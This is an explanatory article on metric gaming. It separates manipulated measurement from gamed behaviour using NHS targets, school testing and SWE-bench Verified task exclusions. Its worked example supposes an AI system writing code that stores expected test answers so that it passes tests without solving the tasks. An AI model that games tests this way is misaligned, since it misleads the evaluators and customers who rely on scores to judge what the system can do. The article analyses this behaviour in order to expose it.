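# Metric gaming in AI evaluation: manipulated measurement and gamed behaviour

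## What is metric gaming, and what are its two forms?

Metric gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. Researchers described it in Soviet factories and British hospitals long before anyone tested a language model. It matters in AI because developers, customers and governments now compare systems largely by their test scores, and a misleading score can lead them to pick the wrong system.

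Metric gaming takes two forms. In measurement manipulation, someone improperly alters how the score is produced, for instance by leaving out cases that went badly or by publishing only the best of several runs. In behavioural gaming, the person or system under test does things that earn points without advancing the intended goal, and the evaluator counts those points correctly. Either form can produce the same headline figure. A recount exposes measurement manipulation but not behavioural gaming, so anyone who suspects a score has to work out which form is present.

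### The basic terms

A metric is a number that someone produces by a stated rule and uses to judge performance, such as the share of patients who wait less than half an hour or the share of exam questions a pupil answers correctly. The goal behind a metric is what the people who set it want to happen or want to know. Goals tend to be hard to measure, so people often measure something related instead. Health ministries that want good medical care, for example, record waiting times, which are easy to collect and which they hope improve when care improves. Waiting times are then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal.

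A proxy usually covers only part of its goal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, describes governing by targets as a kind of synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. The paper also uses earlier writers' distinction between dials and tin openers. A dial gives a reading that a manager can act on, while a tin opener, like most performance indicators, only gives the manager a reason to investigate.

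In AI testing, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The tasks might be answering mathematics questions or repairing faults in a computer program. The scorer, which may be a person, a program or a second AI model, decides whether an answer counts as correct. The harness is the software around the model during the test: its prompts, tools, memory and limits. A language model on its own only produces text, and the harness lets it run a program, open a file or try again after an error, so the same model can score differently in two harnesses. The denominator is the number of cases used to calculate a rate, so sixty correct answers give a score of 60% if the denominator is 100 questions, but 75% if it is 80.

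NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that an international network of nine countries and the European Union wrote for outside evaluators, uses the term "measurement construct" for what a test should capture, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. "Construct validity" is the degree to which the test captures that ability. According to the guide, construct validity can suffer before anyone tries to game the test. Once evaluators decide to automate marking, they drift towards testing abilities that a machine can mark easily, and may end up preferring the proxy to the ability they cared about.

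### How a score comes about

A published score is the result of several steps. For example, a benchmark might have 100 programming tasks, each with automatic tests that the finished code has to pass.

1. The system acts. It reads the task, writes code and hands it in.
2. The harness records what happened: the code, the output of the tests, perhaps a note that the machine crashed halfway.
3. The evaluator settles which cases count. If a server failure ruined three tasks, the evaluator might exclude them, which means leaving them out of both the successes and the denominator.
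4. The scorer marks each remaining case, and a formula turns the marks into a figure. The formula might allow one attempt per task, or take the best of five.
5. The developer publishes something: one figure or several, for one version of the model or all of them, with or without a note on the conditions.

Behavioural gaming happens at step 1, while measurement manipulation can happen at any later step and may involve people who had no part in the behaviour being tested. For example, a sales department can misreport how a programmer's honest code performs.

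The declared rule links the steps. It is the published or agreed account of what counts, under which conditions, and how to compute the score. NAAIMES's nearest equivalent is the "evaluation protocol", which covers the choice of items, the prompt format, and how evaluators query the model and score its output. Under the guide, scoring criteria should be the same for every model in a comparison. Prompts and settings may vary between models if the aim is to measure each one's best performance, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Tuning a prompt is therefore not a breach in itself. Whether it distorts a comparison depends on what the declared rule allows and whether the developer tells readers about it.

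### The test that separates the forms

Suppose an honest observer applied the declared rule from scratch to a full record of what the system did. Would the observer get the published number?

If the answer is no, the measurement is wrong, and it counts as manipulated if someone changed it improperly. Evaluators sometimes have good reason to change a count, such as when a question turns out to have a faulty answer key. If the answer is yes but the goal is still not served, the fault lies in the behaviour or in the proxy that rewarded it.

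The question holds the behaviour fixed and varies only how it is counted, so an observer can answer it without knowing anyone's motives. Motives matter afterwards, because a published figure can be wrong without manipulation, as when a clerk makes a typing error. Similarly, a weak proxy can overstate the ability of a system that nobody steered towards it. A model might do well on multiple-choice medical questions and badly with patients because the questions cover little of what doctors do. A gap between the score and the goal is therefore grounds for suspecting gaming, but a finding of gaming also needs some account of how the behaviour came to follow the score.

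The test also requires a declared rule that is definite enough to apply, and often the rule is too vague. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, asked in 2026 for comments on draft guidance for benchmark testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". If a benchmark's rule does not specify the number of attempts, one honest observer may allow one attempt and another five, and they will report different numbers for the same model. A developer who picks the more flattering reading has broken no written rule. Bevan and Hood, writing about hospitals, group this sort of conduct with the manipulation of data, listing the exploitation of ambiguous definitions alongside outright fabrication. That seems right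 when the developer does not disclose the choice, but if the developer does, readers can at least adjust for it.

A little notation makes the separation exact. Let R be the reported score, M the score that the declared rule gives when someone applies it correctly, and V the score that a direct check of the goal would give. Then

R − V = (R − M) + (M − V)

The equation holds for any numbers because the M's cancel. It splits the gap between the reported score and the goal into a part that comes from measuring (R − M) and a part that comes from the proxy and the behaviour it rewards (M − V). All three quantities have to be in the same unit, here a percentage of the same 100 tasks.

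R, M and V differ a good deal in how easy they are to find. R is in the press release. An auditor can recompute M if the records survive and the rule is clear. V is often unknown, because if the goal were easy to check directly, few people would have used a proxy. Evaluators can estimate V from a sample. NAAIMES recommends something close to this, which is to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative set of answers. For the programming benchmark, experienced engineers would read some of the code that passed and say whether it does the job. Their verdict is also a measurement with errors, so even a careful estimate of M − V has a margin of error.

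### A worked example

Return to the 100 programming tasks, and suppose that the system truly solves 60 of them. An honest report gives 60%.

In one version, the developer drops 20 of the 40 failures from the count. The successes stay at 60, the denominator shrinks to 80, and the score becomes 60/80 = 75%. In another version, the developer counts everything, but for 15 of the tasks that the system cannot solve, it writes code that passes the tests without doing what the task requires. If a task requires a program that sorts any list, and the tests use only three lists, the code can store the three expected answers and return the right one. The score is then 75/100, again 75%.

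| What happened | Passes counted | Denominator | R | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, honest count | 60 | 100 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 failures dropped | 60 | 80 | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 tasks passed but not solved | 75 | 100 | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Both together | 75 | 80 | 93.75% | 75% | 60% |

A customer who sees only the 75% score cannot tell the middle rows apart, and would be equally disappointed by either system. Both would also rank above a competitor that honestly scored 70%. The two problems need different remedies. An auditor with the full log can correct for the dropped failures by restoring the 20 cases, which returns the score to 60%. Recounting won't reveal the stored answers, because the score will still be 75%. Detecting them requires better tests or reading the code.

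In the last row, both terms contribute to the 33.75-point gap between report and goal. The exclusions add 18.75 points and the behaviour adds 15. Dropping 20 failures added only 15 points when the system was honest. It adds more here because more passes are divided by the smaller denominator. The two forms therefore compound, and a reader who finds one should not assume it explains the whole gap.

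The two effects can also cancel out. Suppose the system passes 15 tasks with stored answers, and a fault in the harness then records 15 passing results as failures. R is 60%, M is 75% and V is 60%. The reported score equals the true one, which hides both the measurement error and the gamed behaviour. If an engineer repairs the harness, the reported score rises to 75% and looks like progress.

The stored answers count towards M only because the declared rule was "passes the tests". If code with stored test answers had counted as a failure under the rule, M would be 60%, and a report of 75% would be a false measurement. The same conduct can therefore be gamed behaviour or manipulated measurement, depending on what the rule's writers thought to specify.

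### Where the distinction comes from

Writers on the subject usually start from two laws of the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He made the observation in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976, after a 1975 conference in Sydney. According to FORRT's open-scholarship glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, the version most people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination results in 1997.

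Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it was meant to monitor. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart came to it independently.

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws differ slightly. Goodhart described a relation between quantities that holds until a government tries to use it for control. This corresponds to M − V, where the proxy and the goal stop moving together. Campbell's law can cover both forms, since it mentions corruption of the indicator as well as distortion of the process behind it. Later usage has blurred the difference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that people have applied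 Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

Neither law specifies what an auditor should look for. Peter Smith, an economist at the University of York, offered a more practical classification in his work on the effects of publishing performance figures for schools, hospitals and other public services. *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (Smith, 1995) lists eight side effects, with misrepresentation and gaming as separate entries. A later York paper, *The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998), defines misrepresentation as the deliberate manipulation of data, including by creative accounting or fraud, "so that reported behaviour differs from actual behaviour", and gaming as "altering behaviour so as to obtain strategic advantage".

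Misrepresentation in this sense is almost the same as measurement manipulation. Smith divided it into fraud and "creative" reporting, which is possible when staff have some discretion over how to record an event. In a typical case, hospital staff interviewed by Goddard and colleagues left clinics out of the waiting-time figures when the consultant had been ill or called away to an emergency, even though the patients had still waited.

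Smith used "gaming" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, to describe managers who hold back because their next target depends on their present results. A manager who cuts costs sharply this year, for example, can expect a tougher target next year. Soviet planners met this constantly, and Bevan and Hood quote a maxim from 1958: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The director's figures are accurate, but the factory produces less than it could. The director accepts a lower score now so that later targets will be easier to meet.

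Goddard and colleagues at York use a separate heading, "measure fixation", for the everyday sense of gaming, which is doing what scores well instead of what helps. Managers "pursue strategies which enhance their success in terms of the reported measure" and lose sight of the underlying objective. "Tunnel vision", which they list separately, is the neglect of whatever the indicators leave out. The term "behavioural gaming" covers measure fixation, much of tunnel vision, and Smith's strategic holding back. In all of these, the data can be true. Goddard and colleagues suggested more auditing to counter misrepresentation, and a wider range of measures, with targets that do not depend on an organisation's own past results, to counter gaming.

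### Four situations behind one reported success

Bevan and Hood took up the question from the position of a ministry that sees only the reports. A hospital reports that it has met its target. The report is compatible with four quite different states of affairs:

- All is well, in the areas that the targets cover and in those they do not.
- The hospital has done what the ministry wanted where it was measured, and has let other work slide to an unacceptable level to get there.
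- The measured performance looks fine, but what staff actually did runs against the purpose of the target. Bevan and Hood's phrase for this is "hitting the target and missing the point".
- The hospital missed the target and concealed the fact by manipulating data.

In the notation above, R = M = V in the first case. In the third, R and M agree but M and V differ. In the fourth, R and M differ. The second is harder to classify because V depends on how broadly one defines the goal. If the ministry wanted only what it measured, say shorter waits for surgery, then M and V agree and the target has worked. If it wanted good care in general, V has to include the wards that lost staff to the surgical lists, and M overstates V. Two people who disagree about whether a score has been gamed may therefore be disagreeing about what the metric was for.

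A ministry could guess fairly well which situation it faced if it knew what sort of people it was dealing with. Bevan and Hood sort them into "saints", who report their own shortcomings; "honest triers", who do not volunteer bad news but do not manipulate the data either; "reactive gamers", who share the ministry's aims but still game the system when they have reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who do not share the aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. But the ministry does not know the mix, and the mix can change. Honest triers who see gamers collect the rewards learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and some of them start gaming too. A target system can therefore begin with mostly truthful reports and end with many fewer, without any visible change in the reports.

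The literature uses "gaming" loosely enough to mislead. Bevan and Hood define it as "reactive subversion" and illustrate it with conduct, yet they count their rational maniacs, who falsify data, among the gamers. *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated?*, a typology of "organisational gaming", puts the massaging of figures and the manoeuvring of organisations under one heading. Smith uses the term more narrowly than either. A reader told that a hospital gamed its target, or that a laboratory gamed a benchmark, therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether a recount would change the figure.

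## What do hospitals and schools show about the two forms?

In 2001 the English Department of Health began publishing yearly "star ratings" for National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the local public bodies that run hospitals or ambulance services. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score, and managers whose trusts did badly could lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without such ratings or the sanctions attached to them, so researchers can compare results with and without the English system.

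Reported performance in England improved fast. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes; three years later, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. But much of the data came from the organisations being rated, and Bevan and Hood found that nobody had audited it systematically. The evidence of gaming comes from scattered inquiries, which show what kinds of gaming occurred much more clearly than how much there was.

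### Altered times and altered lists

The ambulance target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes. When a service records its times honestly, the number of responses falls a little unevenly as the minutes pass, with no spike at eight. In some trusts, inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found a spike in the number of responses recorded at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that someone had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to just under the limit. The commission found evidence of such "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts.

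This is a clear case of measurement manipulation, at least where staff did it on purpose, because the recorded arrival time changes but the actual one does not. An observer who applied the eight-minute rule to the true arrival times would get a lower percentage, but a recount from the altered log would reproduce the published figure.

The alterations raised recorded performance by only 2% to 6%, according to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003). That could lift a trust over the 75% line, but it could not explain a rise from 40% to nearly 70%. Some of the alterations may not have been dishonest. The commission blamed loose guidelines and poor understanding of software, among other things, and The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'give false 999 figures'* reported that the commission could not tell deliberate fiddling from bad record-keeping. For example, software that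 discards the seconds would record 8 minutes 50 seconds as 8 minutes without anyone meaning to deceive.

A Department of Health audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 old ambulance trusts had still not followed the official guidance. 4NI's *Ambulance response times 'wrong'* (2006) lists the problems as clocks started late, unsynchronised computer clocks and incorrect data management. The incorrect data management mostly meant "calls being recategorised in accordance with the response time achieved", according to the auditors, quoted in Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times*. A category A call could be moved to another category if the crew arrived late.

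Recategorising late calls raises the score without changing any response times. Suppose a service receives 100 category A calls and reaches 70 of them within eight minutes, which gives 70%. If staff then downgrade seven of the late calls, the score becomes 70 out of 93, or 75.3%, which meets the target. Staff are supposed to set the category when the call comes in, so a correct recount would put the seven calls back in category A. Even without recategorisation, two trusts with the same percentage may have been reporting on very different sets of emergencies, because the share of emergency calls logged as category A ranged from under 10% to over 50% across trusts.

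Hospitals had similar opportunities to adjust their waiting lists. *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists*, a December 2001 report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examined nine trusts. The adjustments affected nearly 6,000 patient records and continued for about three years or more at three of the trusts. Junior staff made some of them by following an established but incorrect procedure, while others looked like deliberate misstatement. Five of the nine cases emerged only after outside pressure.

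The star ratings were not to blame for all of this, because some of it began before they existed. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary proceedings, dates the adjustments at St Bartholomew's and the London from 1996 and those at Plymouth from 1998. Hospitals then worked under an older limit of 18 months, with much weaker sanctions.

In 2002 another watchdog, the Audit Commission, spot-checked 41 trusts. Bevan and Hood report that it found reporting errors at 19 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three. The Independent's *Waiting list figures fixed in bid to hit NHS targets* puts the total with errors at 22, so the three seem to be additional to the 19. Most of the wrong figures were therefore not shown to be manipulated. Digital Health's *Poor IT Systems Contributing to NHS Waiting List Errors* (2003) reports that the auditors identified computer problems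 as a possible factor at over half the sites. Counting every discrepancy as gaming would overstate the problem about sevenfold here, though a count of proven intent alone will probably miss some cases.

According to BBC News' *Hospitals 'fiddled' waiting list figures* (2003), one of the hospitals' deliberate methods was to offer patients unsuitable appointments and put them at the bottom of the list if they could not attend. If the rule lets a wait start again only after a genuine offer, this is manipulated measurement rather than gamed behaviour, even though staff did make the offers, because an honest observer would keep counting from the original start date and record a longer wait than the hospital reported.

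### Accurate figures, worse care

Some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The four-hour clock did not run while patients were outside, so every recorded time could be correct even though patients had waited longer. The waiting ambulances also could not answer other calls. Bevan and Hood point to the death of a teenage boy, which a newspaper report connected with a two-hour ambulance delay.

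Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals also drafted in extra staff for the weeks when the department measured performance, and cancelled operations scheduled for those weeks. The resulting figures were true but didn't show much about performance during the rest of the year. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and during the 2005 election campaign a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many practices met it by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. A patient who wanted to come in next Thursday had to ring again on Tuesday or Wednesday.

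The target at Bristol Eye Hospital limited how long new patients waited for a first outpatient appointment but did not cover follow-up visits, and the harm fell on follow-up patients. The hospital's clinical director, Richard Harrad, told a parliamentary committee that the hospital had met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003) reported that the hospital cancelled more than 1,000 appointments a month and that some patients waited 20 months beyond their planned date. Over two years, 25 patients lost vision, most of them with glaucoma or diabetes.

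The figure of 25 comes from clinical incident forms, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low. It includes one elderly woman who became totally blind and others who lost part of their sight. The committee's chairman, Tony Wright, complained in a debate in Hansard (2004) that the number had grown in the press from tens to hundreds, and then to thousands by the time it reached *The Sun*. We can't tell from the count how many of the 25 would have kept their sight without the target, because an overstretched clinic would have had to delay some patients anyway. Harrad did not think targets were bad in themselves, but objected that these had come without extra money.

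Still, the case is the clearest example of behavioural gaming in the NHS evidence. The waits for first appointments may have been as short as the hospital claimed, but the hospital achieved them by sacrificing appointments that the target did not cover. An auditor who checked only the first-appointment data would have found nothing wrong.

Publishing death rates may have had a similar effect on surgeons. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that some became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often stand to gain most from surgery. When only about 2% of patients die, one extra death makes a large difference to a surgeon's yearly figure. A surgeon who turns such patients away improves that figure by changing which cases are counted, as the ambulance service did when it downgraded its late calls. But the ambulance service had received the calls it dropped from the count, whereas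 the surgeon never performed the operations, so the surgeon's death rate is accurate.

### The trolley in the hallway

Another target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, so that people would not spend a day or a night on a trolley. Inspectors found that staff had moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds. This response is hard to classify as either manipulated measurement or gamed behaviour.

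Staff move a trolley on the ward, which suggests behavioural gaming, but they call it a bed in the records, which suggests measurement manipulation. The test from the previous section depends instead on what an honest observer would count. Suppose that, out of 100 emergency patients, 80 reach an ordinary ward bed within 12 hours, 15 lie on trolleys in a hallway, and five are still in A&E. The hospital reports that 95% reached a bed in time.

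| If the declared rule defines a bed as | Reported score | Score under the rule | Share in a real bed | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A staffed place on a ward | 95% | 80% | 80% | Measurement manipulation |
| Any place outside A&E | 95% | 95% | 80% | Behavioural gaming |

The 15 patients are equally badly off in both rows, and only the definition differs.

Honest observers would probably agree that a trolley is not a bed, though they could in principle disagree if the rule says only "bed". Everyone knew the target as the "trolley-wait" target, and a limit on trolley waits makes little sense if a trolley counts as a bed. The case is therefore measurement manipulation, of the kind Smith called creative reporting. A better definition would not have stopped anyone from wheeling trolleys into hallways, but it would have given an inspector grounds to correct the figure.

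### Official waits and remembered waits

In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in A&E. In a patient survey for the same year, 77% said their visit took less than four hours.

A gap of 19 points is too large to ignore, but it does not prove that anyone manipulated the data. Altered times would produce such a gap, but so would ambulance queues, since patients may count the time they spent outside the door while the hospital correctly leaves it out. Patients' faulty memory could also contribute, as could a higher response rate among those who had waited a long time. In the notation of the previous section, the survey is a rough attempt to measure V, and it cannot be used to divide the gap into R − M and M − V. An auditor would have to follow a sample of patients from the ambulance to the ward with an independent clock to do that. The recording systems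 were not good enough to settle the question afterwards. The National Audit Office had found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time, and some of the systems were more than ten years old.

The survey is more informative about the trend. The share of patients reporting a visit of under four hours had risen by eight points from 69% two years earlier. Patients had no target to meet and no obvious reason to start remembering their visits as shorter than they were. The rise therefore suggests that waits did get shorter, even if 96% overstates how short they became.

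### Real improvement alongside gaming

Defenders of the targets could reasonably reply that long waits were reported less often in England than in the rest of the UK. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported as waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The share of people on the list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, and reported waits in those three countries had not generally improved.

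Goddard and colleagues had identified a weakness in this reply before the star ratings existed, which is that judging a target by the indicator it rewards is circular. They give the example of New York, where death rates after surgery fell once the state began to publish them. The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, so critics argued that hospitals might simply have recorded more risk factors, which lowers the adjusted rate even if as many patients die. Death rates also fell by a similar amount in Massachusetts, which did not publish them.

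Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, partly addressed this circularity. They used individual admission records from England and Scotland from 1997 to 2004, and measured each wait from the decision to admit a patient to the day of admission. They compared how waits changed in the two countries after the English policy began, so that any trend common to both would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds, fell by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11%, so hospitals did not shorten waits by treating fewer people.

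Other comparisons gave similar results. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares England with Wales. The main difference between them after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that failed. Propper and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work also found that the targets had shortened waits. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* reports that Scotland later caught up with England after tightening accountability for its own targets, although LSE was promoting its own professor's research.

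Propper and colleagues also found that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could "suspend" patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped their clocks, or remove them from the list. Both are legitimate when the reason is real. But suspensions increased when a hospital was closer to missing its target, which should not happen if the reasons were always medical or personal. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on a hospital as the share of its waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated within the quarter. For each extra percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%, suspensions by about 2% and removals by more than 2.5%.

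The paper compares a hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure with one at the 10th. The first would admit about 400 more patients a quarter, remove about 180 more from its list and suspend about 70 more. So the same hospitals, under the same target, treated more people and also dropped more from the count.

Propper and colleagues judge the hospitals too generously. They conclude that the removals and suspensions were probably better list management, or too few to matter, because they found no sign of harm to patients and deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland. But the death rates cover only admitted patients, so they omit anyone who dropped off the list and was never treated, as they acknowledge. Their conclusion also relies on a definition of gaming that requires harm. Under the definition used here, a suspension without a proper reason falsifies the reported figure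 whether or not the patient suffers. However, the data do not identify who was suspended or why, so nobody can say how many of the extra suspensions were improper.

Sources also disagree about whether hospitals treated people in the wrong order. Public Finance's *Waiting time targets put before urgent operations* (2001) reports that almost 300 of 558 consultants told the National Audit Office they would depart from clinical priority to help meet waiting-list targets, and about a fifth said they had done so frequently in 1999/2000. Propper and colleagues looked for this effect but did not find it, as hospitals under more pressure admitted just as large a share of urgent cases within 14 days. The two findings are compatible if consultants mostly swapped patients with similar needs, or if the practice was already common before the star ratings. In either case, the admissions data do not support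 the more alarming reading of the survey.

Club Troppo's blog post *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a later economics paper on the four-hour A&E target. The paper estimates that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. Doctors also changed their medical decisions to meet it, treating patients more intensively and admitting more of them to expensive hospital beds. The paper also found 14% fewer deaths, and its evidence suggests that the shorter waits were responsible rather than the additional admissions. Establishing gaming therefore requires checking what happened to the goal as well as whether behaviour was distorted. Patient care seems to have improved under the four-hour target, despite the ambulance queues.

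### Altered answers and missing pupils

Schools judged on test results have produced both false records and absences that helped their scores. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt studied teachers who changed their pupils' answers. They searched several years of test results from Chicago's public schools for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, when the pupils had another teacher. They also looked for suspicious answers in the year of the jump, such as the same string of correct answers on many pupils' sheets. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

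A teacher who rubs out a wrong answer and fills in the right one does what the ambulance staff did with the 8-minute-40-second journey. This raises the pupil's recorded score without changing the pupil's performance. Marking the altered sheet again doesn't reveal the change, so in 2002 the Chicago school system retested about 120 classrooms under supervision, including some with large gains but no suspicious answers. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, which exposed the cheating, while the others kept most of their gains, which cleared some very good teachers.

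Schools can also raise a pass rate by choosing who sits the test. In Texas in the 1990s, a school's rating depended on pass rates, and some pupils, including many in special education, were exempt. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Cullen and Randall Reback compared changes in exemption rates between groups of pupils within a school, and between schools with more and less to gain. They found what they call a moderate degree of strategic behaviour. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler followed individual pupils in six large Florida counties. They found that after the state introduced its testing regime, schools became significantly more likely to reclassify pupils from poor families and those with low past scores as disabled.

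Exempting pupils who would fail raises a school's pass rate by reducing the denominator. If 70 of 100 pupils would pass, the rate is 70%. Exempting ten of the other 30 leaves 70 passes out of 90, or 77.8%. To gain as much by teaching, the school would have to get about eight more pupils to pass. The same arithmetic applies when a hospital suspends a patient who is about to breach the limit, or an ambulance service downgrades a late call.

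Exempting a pupil is manipulation if the school stretched her diagnosis to remove her score, since an honest observer would include it and get a lower figure. If she has a disability that meets the criteria, the rule excludes her and the school has reported its score correctly. The studies can show that exemptions rose where they helped the school most, but not which diagnoses were wrong. Some of the pupils may have had real needs that nobody recorded until the school had a reason to. The label can also change how a school teaches the child, so a decision made to improve the figures may also help or harm her education.

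As with hospitals, the pressure on schools may have done some good despite the gaming. Pupils in Wales fell behind those in England after the Welsh government abolished school league tables, according to the Institute for Government's *Using targets to improve public services*. LSE likewise cites research by a Bristol team that found that grades at age 16 suffered in Wales. But league tables reward exam grades, so some of the English advantage could reflect better exam preparation rather than more learning. A test with no consequences for the schools would give a fairer comparison.

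## How do exclusions and denominator changes alter a score?

When an ambulance service downgrades a late call or a school exempts a struggling pupil, its success rate rises because the denominator shrinks. Evaluators leave tasks out of AI benchmarks for many reasons, often innocent ones, and this can change the score in the same way even though the system performs as before.

### Leaving cases out

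Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and the evaluator leaves out k of them. If the system passes s of the tasks that remain, the reported score is s/(n − k). If the system failed all k omitted tasks, its full score is only s/n, and the omission has added

s/(n − k) − s/n = (s/n) × k/(n − k)

Excluding a given number of failures adds more points when the score on the full task set is higher. In the earlier example, dropping 20 failures from 100 tasks raised the score from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15 points. The same exclusion would raise a score of 20% by only 5 points.

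Suppose a developer leaves out k of a benchmark's n tasks and its system passes s of the rest. People outside the developer often don't know how the system would have done on the omitted tasks, so the full score could be anywhere from s/n, if it would have failed them all, to (s + k)/n, if it would have passed them all. This range is k/n wide, so leaving out 5% of the tasks creates five percentage points of uncertainty whatever the score. The reported score, s/(n − k), falls within the range, but it matches the full score only if the system would have passed the omitted tasks at the same rate as the rest. Anyone who presents it as the score for the whole benchmark is assuming this, perhaps without noticing.

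Exclusions mislead most when two systems have similar scores. Suppose that developer A's system passes 60 of 100 tasks and developer B's passes 58. B drops ten failures and reports 58/90, or 64.4%, more than four points ahead of A. A reader who doesn't know about the missing tasks will wrongly conclude that B's system is better. A reader who knows only that ten tasks are missing can work out that B's full score is between 58% and 68%, but A's 60% falls inside that range, so this reader can't tell which system is better.

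Scoring both systems on the same 90 tasks does not necessarily make the comparison fair. If A's system passed eight of the ten tasks that B dropped, A scores 52/90, or 57.8%, and B's lead grows. A shared subset gives a fair comparison only if nobody chose it by looking at one system's failures.

### SWE-bench Verified: 477 tasks out of 500

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI presented in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem and has to write a fix, which the scorer checks by running tests. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, experts screened the tasks by reviewing 1,699 from an older benchmark, with three reviewers for each, to filter out unfair tests, vague instructions and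 tests that failed because of the computer setup.

Some setup problems evidently remained. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports a score of 54.6% for that model and says in the text that this omits 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions "could not run on our infrastructure". It adds that counting those tasks as failures would lower the score to 52.1%. A footnote lists every omitted task.

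A score of 54.6% on 477 tasks amounts to about 260.4 passes (not a whole number, perhaps because OpenAI averaged several runs). Dividing by 500 gives the restated score of 52.1%, which is the lower bound from the formula above. If GPT-4.1 had passed all 23 omitted tasks, the full score would have been 283.4/500, or 56.7%.

OpenAI used the same subset when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) repeats the list of 23 tasks and reports 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. This time OpenAI did not restate the scores with the omitted tasks as failures, but readers can do so themselves:

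| Model | Reported score on 477 tasks | On 500, if all 23 fail | On 500, if all 23 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

The ranges for GPT-5 and o3 do not overlap, so GPT-5 would have scored higher than o3 on the full benchmark regardless of the results on the missing tasks.

The comparison with rivals is less secure. OpenAI called GPT-5 state of the art based on its score of 74.9%, but its table compared only OpenAI models. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released a Claude model that scored 74.5%. A methodology note in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* states that this score is out of all 500 tasks, while OpenAI's scores are out of 477. To overtake Claude on the full set, GPT-5 would have had to pass about 16 of the 23 omitted tasks. At its usual rate it would have passed 17, so two more failures than expected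 would have put it behind. The two companies also used different prompts and tools, so a lead of 0.4 points would have meant little even on identical tasks.

There is little sign that OpenAI picked the 23 tasks to make its models look better. It named them, kept the same list for models released months apart, and at first published the less favourable figure too. Seven of the tasks come from a single project, the plotting library matplotlib, as one would expect if the problem was installing particular software. Other evaluators had similar problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, calls such exclusions "fairly common practice" on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*. It leaves out 16 tasks, for reasons such as tests that need internet access, and reports that Anthropic itself used only 489 tasks for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

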